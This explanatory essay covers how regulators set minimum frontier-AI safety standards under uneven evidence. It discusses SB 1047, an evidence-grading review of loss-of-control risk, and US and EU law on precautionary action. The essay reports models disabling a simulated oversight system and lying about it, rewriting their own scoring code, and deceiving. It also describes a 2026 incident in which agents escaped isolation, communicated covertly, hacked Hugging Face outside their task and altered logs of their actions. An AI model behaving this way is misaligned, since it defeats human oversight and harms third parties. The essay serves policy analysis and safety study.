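# Minimum AI Safety Standards Across Borders: How Regulators Act on Uncertain Risks

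## What a minimum safety standard is and why evidence for AI risks is uneven

A minimum safety standard for advanced AI is a duty that every developer within a law's scope must meet, even where a particular country adds stricter rules. It might require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or to report serious accidents to a public authority. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to do many kinds of task) at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The evidence for the harms that worry regulators varies widely. Some harms already have victims, while others have appeared only in laboratory studies, forecasts or theory.

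California's legislature faced this difficulty in May 2025. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote to prepare for a hearing, compared two kinds of AI. Automated decision systems, which score patients, tenants or defendants, had a long record of failure. In a 2021 study, a sepsis prediction tool used by hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of cases. Frontier models had no comparable record. The committee wrote that their risks were "speculative and remote" for the moment but might have catastrophic or even existential consequences. It asked how the legislature should weigh these risks. Which kind of AI legislators would address first depends on whether they give more weight to the record of failure or to the worst possible outcome.

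### Risk, evidence and proof

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Where both are known, a regulator can multiply them to get the expected loss. A harm that has a one-in-two chance of happening in a given year and would cost $500 million has an expected loss of $250 million a year. A harm that has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would cost $500 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year, twice as much, even though the harm almost never occurs.

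Now suppose nobody can defend the one-in-a-thousand figure, and informed estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in 20. The expected loss is then between $5 million and $25 billion a year, a range so wide that the calculation is no longer much help. This is usually the case with speculative risks, which are supported mainly by theory, forecasts, or studies that may or may not apply to real use. An evidenced risk is supported by recorded harm or by studies that do apply to real use.

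"Speculative" here describes the evidence, not the likelihood or size of the harm; in the example, the true chance may well be one in 20. The California committee's phrase combined two claims. "Speculative" was a fair description of the evidence, but "remote" describes likelihood, and thin evidence supports a low estimate no better than a high one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) avoids this problem by grading the quality of the evidence, on the ground that exact probabilities would be hard to justify. Under this approach, weak evidence is a reason to collect more.

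The evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence must be before a regulator may or should act. The burden of proof determines whether the regulator must show that a system is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. The two are easily confused, but one can change without the other. In 2023 prominent AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, during which developers and outside experts would write protocols to make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The prosecution has to meet that standard in a criminal trial, but here the developer would in effect have to meet it. Later that year a group of scientists from China, the US, Britain, Europe and Canada also wanted developers to carry the burden, but with a looser standard, under which they would demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems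 would not cross defined red lines.

The burden of proof matters more when evidence is scarce, because whichever side carries it will tend to lose for lack of evidence. Choosing who carries it can therefore decide the outcome before anyone has examined a model.

### Why the evidence is uneven

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, divided AI risks into two groups. It found clear and established evidence of harm from scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. The evidence was unclear but growing for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system. Experts who read the same material on this second group reached very different conclusions,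 with some thinking such harms were decades away and others expecting them within months.

A risk can move between groups quickly. Bommasani and colleagues based their grouping on the first *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments initiated in 2023. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) already counted cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence, and noted that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they still had to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

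Evidence for AI risks is uneven partly because some harms have already happened and others have not. Scams have victims and bank records, while harms that would require a more capable model than any yet built have left no evidence. The evidence is also uneven because developers hold much of the information. They know what data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, in part for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. They also have more capable models in-house than the public can use. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with growth of about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Even the developers' own tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use.

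Limited evidence of a risk may mean that there is little to find, that nobody with access has looked, or that somebody looked and did not publish. Senator Andy Kim raised the last concern at a US Senate hearing in September 2026, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Companies may never disclose many incidents involving AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight), so policymakers do not know how common these incidents are.

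Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators need not wait for recorded harm. They count theory, simulation and comparison with past technologies as proper evidence for policy, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. This comparison slightly overstates how well AI research can predict harm. Physicists could calculate the force of a bomb from a well-tested theory, whereas Bommasani and colleagues call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. Theory can still count as evidence about AI, but it deserves less weight than it gets in physics, at least until it has a record of successful predictions.

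### The evidence dilemma

The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Evidence about AI's effects on society also emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. The 2025 edition of their review added that if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting could make mitigation impossible.

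These mistakes harm different people. An unnecessary rule costs developers money, takes up their time, and deprives the public of any useful products it delays or prevents. A missing rule often harms third parties who never bought or used the model, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough investment in safety. Bommasani and colleagues stress that early choices tend to persist, and this applies both to a badly written rule and to an industry that has grown up without one.

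One well-known approach to uncertain risks is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection against serious harm. A regulator who accepts this principle must still decide which protection to choose and how much evidence is enough.

### Why national rules leave gaps

A company can train a frontier model in one country and sell access to it in almost every other. Developers in the US produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and developers in China another 24.2%, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, which left about one in nine for the rest of the world. Most governments that want a safety standard therefore want it for models made elsewhere, under another state's supervision or under none. They can set conditions for sale at home, but they have no power to inspect the training, and conditions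 of sale do little against an attacker who runs a model from abroad. Governments acknowledged that the technology crosses borders in November 2026, when they described frontier models as technologies that "transcend national borders" in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published.

A strict country also risks being undercut. Bengio and colleagues describe regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules. Even if no firm moves, lawmakers may hold back from regulating because they expect a rival country to do the same. At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters saw policymakers "between a rock and a hard place" because slower development could put the US at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

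Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents loose in its own economy. His doubt is reasonable, and China has issued its own AI safety governance framework. But an American legislator cannot tell from a published framework how strictly Beijing supervises its laboratories. Missing information about other governments thus adds to the fear of being undercut, much as missing information about models adds to the evidence dilemma.

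International coordination would help with both, but it limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can mean long negotiations among countries with different priorities. These drawbacks are smaller with a common minimum than with a uniform code, since each country can still set stricter rules. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety outlined such a minimum in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. States would adopt a small set of measures: registration of models, disclosure, and tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that call for a response. An international body would ensure that states adopted them.

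### From Bletchley to the 2026 hearings

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of them. They placed no binding duties on developers and accepted that national approaches might differ.

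In 2024, California's legislature considered a firmer bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began and be able to shut a model down promptly. Before using or releasing a model, they would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from developing or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these requirements.

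Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so strict standards would apply to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted any framework to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

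One of the first two objections is that the bill is too narrow, and the other is that it is too broad. Meeting either would require matching the rules more closely to the risks, and in 2024 hardly anyone had the evidence to do that. Newsom did not think this justified doing nothing. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress failed to act. By his count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, so such a law would have reached well beyond it. To get more evidence, he commissioned the study that Bommasani and colleagues delivered in June 2025.

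By then, new evidence supported both sides of the argument. Developers had found ways to improve models by using more computation when they answer questions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a model could reach a given level of performance with less training computation than before. A threshold set in 2024 on training computation alone would already have been becoming outdated. Warnings about the risks had also grown stronger. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither company had any duties under SB 1047, and California did not enact SB 53, a narrower transparency law, until that September.

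Meanwhile, the US government had begun to give AI safety less priority. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

The mood changed again in 2026. In February Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international review, told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". He meant early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes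 frontier AI control call*. At the Senate hearing that month, lawmakers who argued that the issue was no longer hypothetical used the break-in as their central example.

Not everyone drew that lesson from the breach. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argued that it did not show an AI going rogue, and that self-serving hype was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objected that talk of rogue agents hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Neither denies that the agents got in. The dispute is over whether the breach is evidence of a dangerous tendency in the models or of a company's poor precautions, and a regulator would write a different rule for each.

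## Grading the evidence for a claimed risk

The dispute over the Hugging Face breach is partly about how much a single event can show. Regulators face the same problem with experiments, surveys and forecasts, each of which may support one claim about a risk but have no bearing on another. Two reviews from 2026 help in assessing such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* covers the main risks of general-purpose AI, and a narrower study applies fixed rules to the evidence on loss of control.

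### Where the evidence is strong

Bengio and colleagues count harms from AI-generated media, like cybersecurity risks, among those with robust empirical evidence. Criminals have used cloned voices to trick executives and relatives into transferring money. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and many fraud victims are too embarrassed to report what happened. A regulator can therefore be sure that these harms occur, but not how common they are.

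It is unclear how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Recorded attacks have also increased, but better detection could explain some of the rise. Tests of hacking ability are hard to interpret too. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

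Research on manipulation includes many experiments but little evidence from real use. In an experiment with almost 77,000 participants, AI-generated arguments on policy issues shifted people's stated agreement by 12 percentage points. On social media, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading is labelled as AI-generated. The true share may be higher, since people often fail to recognise AI text; in one study they mistook it for human writing 77% of the time. Still, real persuaders have to reach an audience and compete with the other views it hears, and most experiments remove both obstacles.

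Law and ethics limit what researchers can find out about how AI affects the risk of biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, which shows that it had relevant knowledge. No one can responsibly test directly whether such knowledge would help a novice build a weapon, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. Governments and companies keep some of the results secret. Experts disagree about how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still protects against this risk.

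The evidence on loss of control comes from laboratory studies and theory. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of their actions. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that it could end in human extinction.

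### Three kinds of validity

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* breaks this last risk into eight properties that could allow an AI system to escape control, such as the ability to deceive people or to copy itself. Risto Uuk and five colleagues drew these properties from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. They then collected 19 studies of the properties. Some studies covered more than one, which gave 25 pairings of a study with a property.

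The reviewers considered three kinds of validity for each pairing:

- **Construct validity** is whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. A model that recognises a test question may have worked out that it is in a test, or it may simply have seen the question in its training data.
- **Content validity** is whether a study covers enough of the property. Copying files to another server is only one part of autonomous replication. A model would also have to obtain computing power and avoid detection.
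- **External validity** is whether the result holds outside the test, in real use. A study of one model in an invented crisis may reveal little about other models doing ordinary work.

Three of the six reviewers independently rated each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided the rating. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into a label for the study. Any "insufficient" rating made the study "speculative". A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings and no "insufficient" ones became "highly plausible" if it found the property and "highly implausible" if it found evidence against it. The remaining studies became "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

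A second set of rules combined the studies of each property. A property got a "highly" label only if at least one study had that label and none pointed the other way, even weakly. If roughly equal numbers of studies pointed each way, the property was labeled "speculative". Otherwise it usually got a "weakly" label in the direction most of the evidence pointed.

"Speculative" has a narrower meaning here than in the distinction between evidenced and speculative risks, which depends on whether studies carry over to real use. None of the 25 pairings received a "reasonable" rating for external validity, so even a property that the reviewers call "weakly plausible" belongs with the speculative risks in the broader sense.

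### Grading one study

The persuasion trial by Salvi and colleagues (2025) is an example of how the rules work. It was a randomised controlled trial, the design medical researchers use to test drugs, which gives good evidence of cause and effect among participants. But the reviewers were assessing how well it supported a broader claim, that AI systems have a general ability to persuade.

All three raters chose "proceed with caution" for construct validity. Their scoring guide prescribes this rating when a study probably captures a property but may confuse it with a related one, such as good writing. They chose it again for content validity, because the trial left out other forms of persuasion. For external validity, two chose caution and one chose "insufficient". The participants were too similar to one another, and the conditions too controlled, for the result to carry over easily to real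 life. The majority rating was therefore caution for all three kinds of validity, which, combined with a positive finding, made the trial "weakly plausible".

If one more rater had chosen "insufficient" for external validity, the trial would have been labelled "speculative". Persuasion as a whole would have kept its label, because a second study of it, by Benton and colleagues, was also rated "weakly plausible". But that study was itself only one vote away from "speculative", so changing two of the 18 votes on persuasion could have changed the label for the whole property.

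### The results for loss of control

The table shows the label for each property and the number of studies on each side. The last column shows the reviewers' estimates of what would happen if raters were stricter or more lenient in doubtful cases.

| Property | What the system does | Studies for / against | Label | Strict / lenient rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Makes plans and pursues goals by itself | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
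| Autonomous replication | Creates and maintains copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues an unintended goal that worked well in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its success is scored | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
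| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Uses knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

The reviewers called the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that keeps this label when the evidence is rated strictly. But in most studies of strategic deception, researchers told the model to pursue a deceptive goal or strongly guided it towards one, so these studies don't show whether a model would start deceiving people without such guidance.

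The evidence on reward hacking has a similar gap. Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some models then rewrote the code that scored them, which no one had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. It remained unknown whether models would do such things without first being trained in environments where they could cheat.

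Autonomous replication is "speculative" for a different reason. Pan and colleagues found evidence for it and Black and colleagues found evidence against it, in studies with identical ratings. A regulator who saw only the label could not tell this conflict from a case where every study was poor. Better studies would help if the evidence were poor, but when results conflict, the regulator needs to find out why.

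### How reliable the grades are

The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and graded evidence on models released up to the middle of that year. By the time they published in October 2026, developers had moved on to more capable models. Any careful review of a fast-moving technology faces this problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, includes a similar warning that governments may get clear evidence too late to use it.

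The review's age may matter most for situational awareness. The reviewers found it "weakly implausible", largely because models failed tests of it in a well-designed study by Phuong and colleagues. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models were starting to show it reliably, both in outside experiments and in developers' own tests. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as showing situational awareness. One study examined whether models can tell when they are being evaluated, and all three raters judged its construct validity "insufficient" because a model might only be remembering a published test.

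That objection is sound if the question is whether a model understands its own situation, but it matters much less to a regulator who relies on test results. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the results are misleading, whether it infers that it is being tested or remembers the questions.

The choice of studies also affects the grades. The reviewers gave priority to work that had influenced the debate about AI safety, which favours striking results over null ones. They argue that this bias makes their conclusion safer, since even a collection tilted towards positive findings supported only a grade of "weakly plausible". A fuller collection would probably not raise that grade, but it could lower it. The grade for goal misgeneralisation rests on a single study, and one opposing study of equal quality would reduce it to "speculative".

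Disagreement among the raters is harder to assess. All three agreed on 60% of the 75 ratings, and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest. But 79% of their individual votes were for "proceed with caution". Three people who each chose that option at random 79% of the time would all choose it about 49% of the time, so the 60% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another measure, designed for lopsided ratings like these, was 0.67.

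A scale on which nearly four in five votes fall in the middle does not separate good studies from bad ones very well. Most studies are labeled either "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and which label they get depends on what they found. All three raters had ties to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and they had access to some of the same AI-generated critiques of the studies. None of this shows that they were wrong, but a regulator would have reason to ask for a second panel with different affiliations.

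Better studies of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would let a model try to spread to computers outside the laboratory. Researchers rightly avoid this, so their tests remain artificial and get lower ratings for external validity. The reviewers conclude that regulators should not hold every risk to the same standard of evidence, because loss of control will tend to look less well supported than an equally large risk that is easier to study. Their point is fair, but people could use it to excuse almost any weak claim. A regulator who makes this allowance should at least ask which test would settle the matter and why nobody can run it safely.

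The rules also give external validity no special weight. A study can earn a "highly" label with "reasonable" ratings for construct and content validity, even if its relevance to real use is in doubt. Phuong and colleagues' study got its "highly implausible" label this way. A regulator setting requirements for products in public use might sensibly want a "reasonable" rating for external validity before treating any finding as strong, but none of the 25 pairings would meet that standard.

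### Why a label is not a probability

The reviewers explicitly reject reading "weakly plausible" as "unlikely", such as a 5 or 10% chance. People can assign very different probabilities to a risk based on the same evidence.

Suppose a study would find signs of a dangerous ability 80% of the time if models had it and, because the set-up is artificial, 40% of the time if they did not. A positive result then doubles the odds that the ability is real. Someone who started at a probability of 1% should move to about 2%, and someone who started at 50% should move to about 67%. Their estimates differ after the same weak study because they started from different views about theory and past trends, which a label such as "weak evidence" leaves out.

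Each label also applies to a single property, while loss of control would require several properties together. The reviewers did not combine the labels into a single estimate because there is no tested model of how the properties interact. Multiplying eight probabilities would be wrong if some properties make others more likely. For example, an AI system that can tell when it is being tested may be better able to deceive its testers.

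Loss of control requires more than abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system must also have a tendency to use its abilities against human control, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* deals mostly with abilities and leaves out the slower route in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. For these reasons, a low grade today does not put an upper limit on the risk from future models.

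### What an incident adds

Real incidents can provide some of the realism that responsible experiments lack. But an incident has no control group, and usually nobody has counted how often the same thing could have happened but did not. Incidents and experiments are therefore evidence about different questions, and a regulator should grade them separately.

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these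 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment.

The investigators had unusually good access, with about 1,300 full transcripts, but their evidence has limits. They spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they called "often-unreliable". They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the text disclosed any removals that were important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Some agents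 had altered the record of their own actions. The alterations found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out others.

These limits barely weaken the evidence that such an attack can happen, because one event is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible or has never happened. Regulators can no longer rely on the statement by Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended before December 2025, that no one had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself in the real world. The event also helps fill the gap in the research on reward hacking, since nobody had set out to make these agents cheat. It is weaker evidence about AI agents in everyday jobs, because OpenAI had assigned these agents to hack software and had given some of them no honest way to succeed.

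It is much less clear how often such events happen. For estimating a rate, the attack is closer to one event than to 700, because the 700 agents shared information and recruited one another. If events of this kind occurred independently and at a steady rate, seeing one in a year would be consistent with a rate from about one every 40 years to between five and six a year, at the 95% confidence level. Even this range may be too narrow, since the rate probably changes as models and safeguards do.

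Other cases make it less likely that this was a freak accident. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, noted that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. These reports suggest that the problem extends beyond one week and one company. The public still cannot work out a rate from them, because it does not know how many comparable runs ended without trouble or how many break-ins went unnoticed.

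The attack also does not show how bad a future one could be. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it had arisen in training. It did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were either, so we cannot tell from its investigation whether the models' tendencies or the company's precautions were more to blame.

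Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. Her first judgement follows fairly directly from the team's findings. The second is a forecast about how future models will behave and whether people will catch them, and a regulator should grade it as one, even though Cotra read the transcripts.

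## What courts and trade rules require before a regulator may act

Once a regulator has graded the evidence for a risk, it must find out whether the law lets it act on evidence of that grade. The answer depends largely on who makes the rule. American courts give legislatures wide discretion. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Laws that restrict speech face stricter review, but a legislature does not generally have to prove that frontier models are dangerous before it makes developers test them. An agency has less discretion because it has only the powers a legislature has given it, and companies can ask a court to check whether its evidence meets the test in the statute.

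### United States: the words of the statute

The best-known American judgment on precaution is *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national agencies. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Lead was known to be poisonous in large amounts, but it was hard to show that lead from petrol was doing harm. People also took in lead from food and old paint, researchers could find no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that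 harm was probable.

The judges upheld the order by five votes to four. They reasoned that a town in the path of a hurricane is in danger even if the storm misses it. They also refused to set a fixed probability of harm, since a small chance of a grave harm can justify a rule as well as a large chance of a lesser one. They cited *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which another appeals court found that a company was endangering health by dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, where several towns got their drinking water. The link to cancer was an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". But because the risk was uncertain, that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering it to stop at once.

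Under a statute like this, an agency may draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", as long as it can justify them rationally. It may not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The D.C. Circuit also let the EPA count lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. Its example was a person with 30 micrograms of lead from the air and 30 from food in a given amount of blood, where neither amount would be dangerous alone but the total of 60 would be. A developer might argue that its model adds only a little to what attackers can already do, but under a statute with this wording that argument could fail for the same reason.

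None of this gives American agencies a general power to act as a precaution. The judges relied on the word "endanger" and contrasted it with another section of the same Act, which required the EPA to find first that a pollutant had an "adverse effect", a phrase they read as actual harm. In 1977 Congress made the precautionary wording more common by rewriting several parts of the Act to cover pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

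The Supreme Court read a workplace safety law more strictly in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Studies showed that benzene caused leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had made no finding that it did so at ten parts per million. The agency presumed that carcinogens have no safe level and left industry to prove otherwise.

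Four of the nine justices concluded that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk", because a safe workplace is not the same as a risk-free one. A fifth voted against OSHA because he thought Congress had handed over too much of its own power. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure posed a significant risk. In their examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. These figures are illustrations by three justices and differ by a factor of a million, but people often quote them as if they were legal limits.

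OSHA seems to have lost more because it had not estimated the risk than because its evidence was too weak. Industry witnesses estimated that keeping the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That maximum equals one death a year per 90,000 workers, or a risk of about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is much closer to one in a thousand than to one in a billion. The Supreme Court expressed no opinion on what findings the record might have supported. In 1987 OSHA did estimate the risk, and adopted the limit of one part per million after all.

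The three justices did not demand scientific certainty. An agency could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. Once it had properly set an exposure limit, it could also require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to levels below that limit, to check whether its assumptions were right.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when reviewing an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Court accepted this assumption because the commission had disclosed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose and overestimated other releases in the same calculation. Deference therefore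 does not always favour precaution. It would probably also protect an agency that examined the laboratory studies of frontier models, explained why it doubted them and decided not to regulate.

The Court returned to the subject in May 2025, when it decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* 8–0 (Kranz and Perls, 2025). According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the majority went beyond precedent by telling judges to defer to agencies on nearly every decision in an environmental review, including its scope and level of detail.

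A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court had ended a different kind of deference to agencies. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible. Now judges must decide for themselves which reading is best. The dispute began when an agency made herring fishers pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats, although Congress had not mentioned such payments for their fishery. The justices left deferential review of facts and policy in place. They also accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The law firm Fredrikson contrasts this ruling on questions of law with the deference to scientific predictions in *Seven County*.

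*Loper Bright* probably does little to weaken *Ethyl*. The *Ethyl* court gave the EPA's reading of the statute "great deference", which a court could no longer do, but it also reached the same reading from the text. *Loper Bright* matters more for AI, because an agency that tried to regulate frontier models under an old statute, such as one on consumer products, would first have to persuade a court that the statute covered them. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it would also need clear authority from Congress for a rule of vast economic and political significance. *Baltimore Gas* would help the agency defend its view of the science only after it had established its authority to act.

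### What evidence reaches federal agencies

Before a federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and consider the comments. These comments become part of the record that judges examine if someone challenges the rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

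About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. The Benzene and *Baltimore Gas* judgments do not stop an agency from relying on a preprint, though a challenger would point it out. More than half of the commenters whose citations could be checked had cited their own organisation's work at least once. 38 of them, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all such citations.

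Tran and colleagues found little support for the fear that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information. But they took the small number of citations from businesses as clear evidence that businesses act as "issue advocates", who try to narrow the options. Citation counts are weak evidence for this, because a developer that reported its own unpublished test results might supply the most useful evidence in the file without citing anything.

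The study did not measure whether any of the evidence influenced a regulator. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

### European Union: more than conjecture

The European Union's treaties mention the precautionary principle only for environmental policy, but its courts have applied it to public health too. In February 2000 the European Commission published a communication on how to use the principle, which offers guidance but does not bind the courts. Under this guidance, officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. They may turn to precaution if the evaluation identifies a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough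 certainty. Their measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones, and officials should weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of doing nothing. They should also review the measures as the science develops, and may require a producer to supply the missing evidence.

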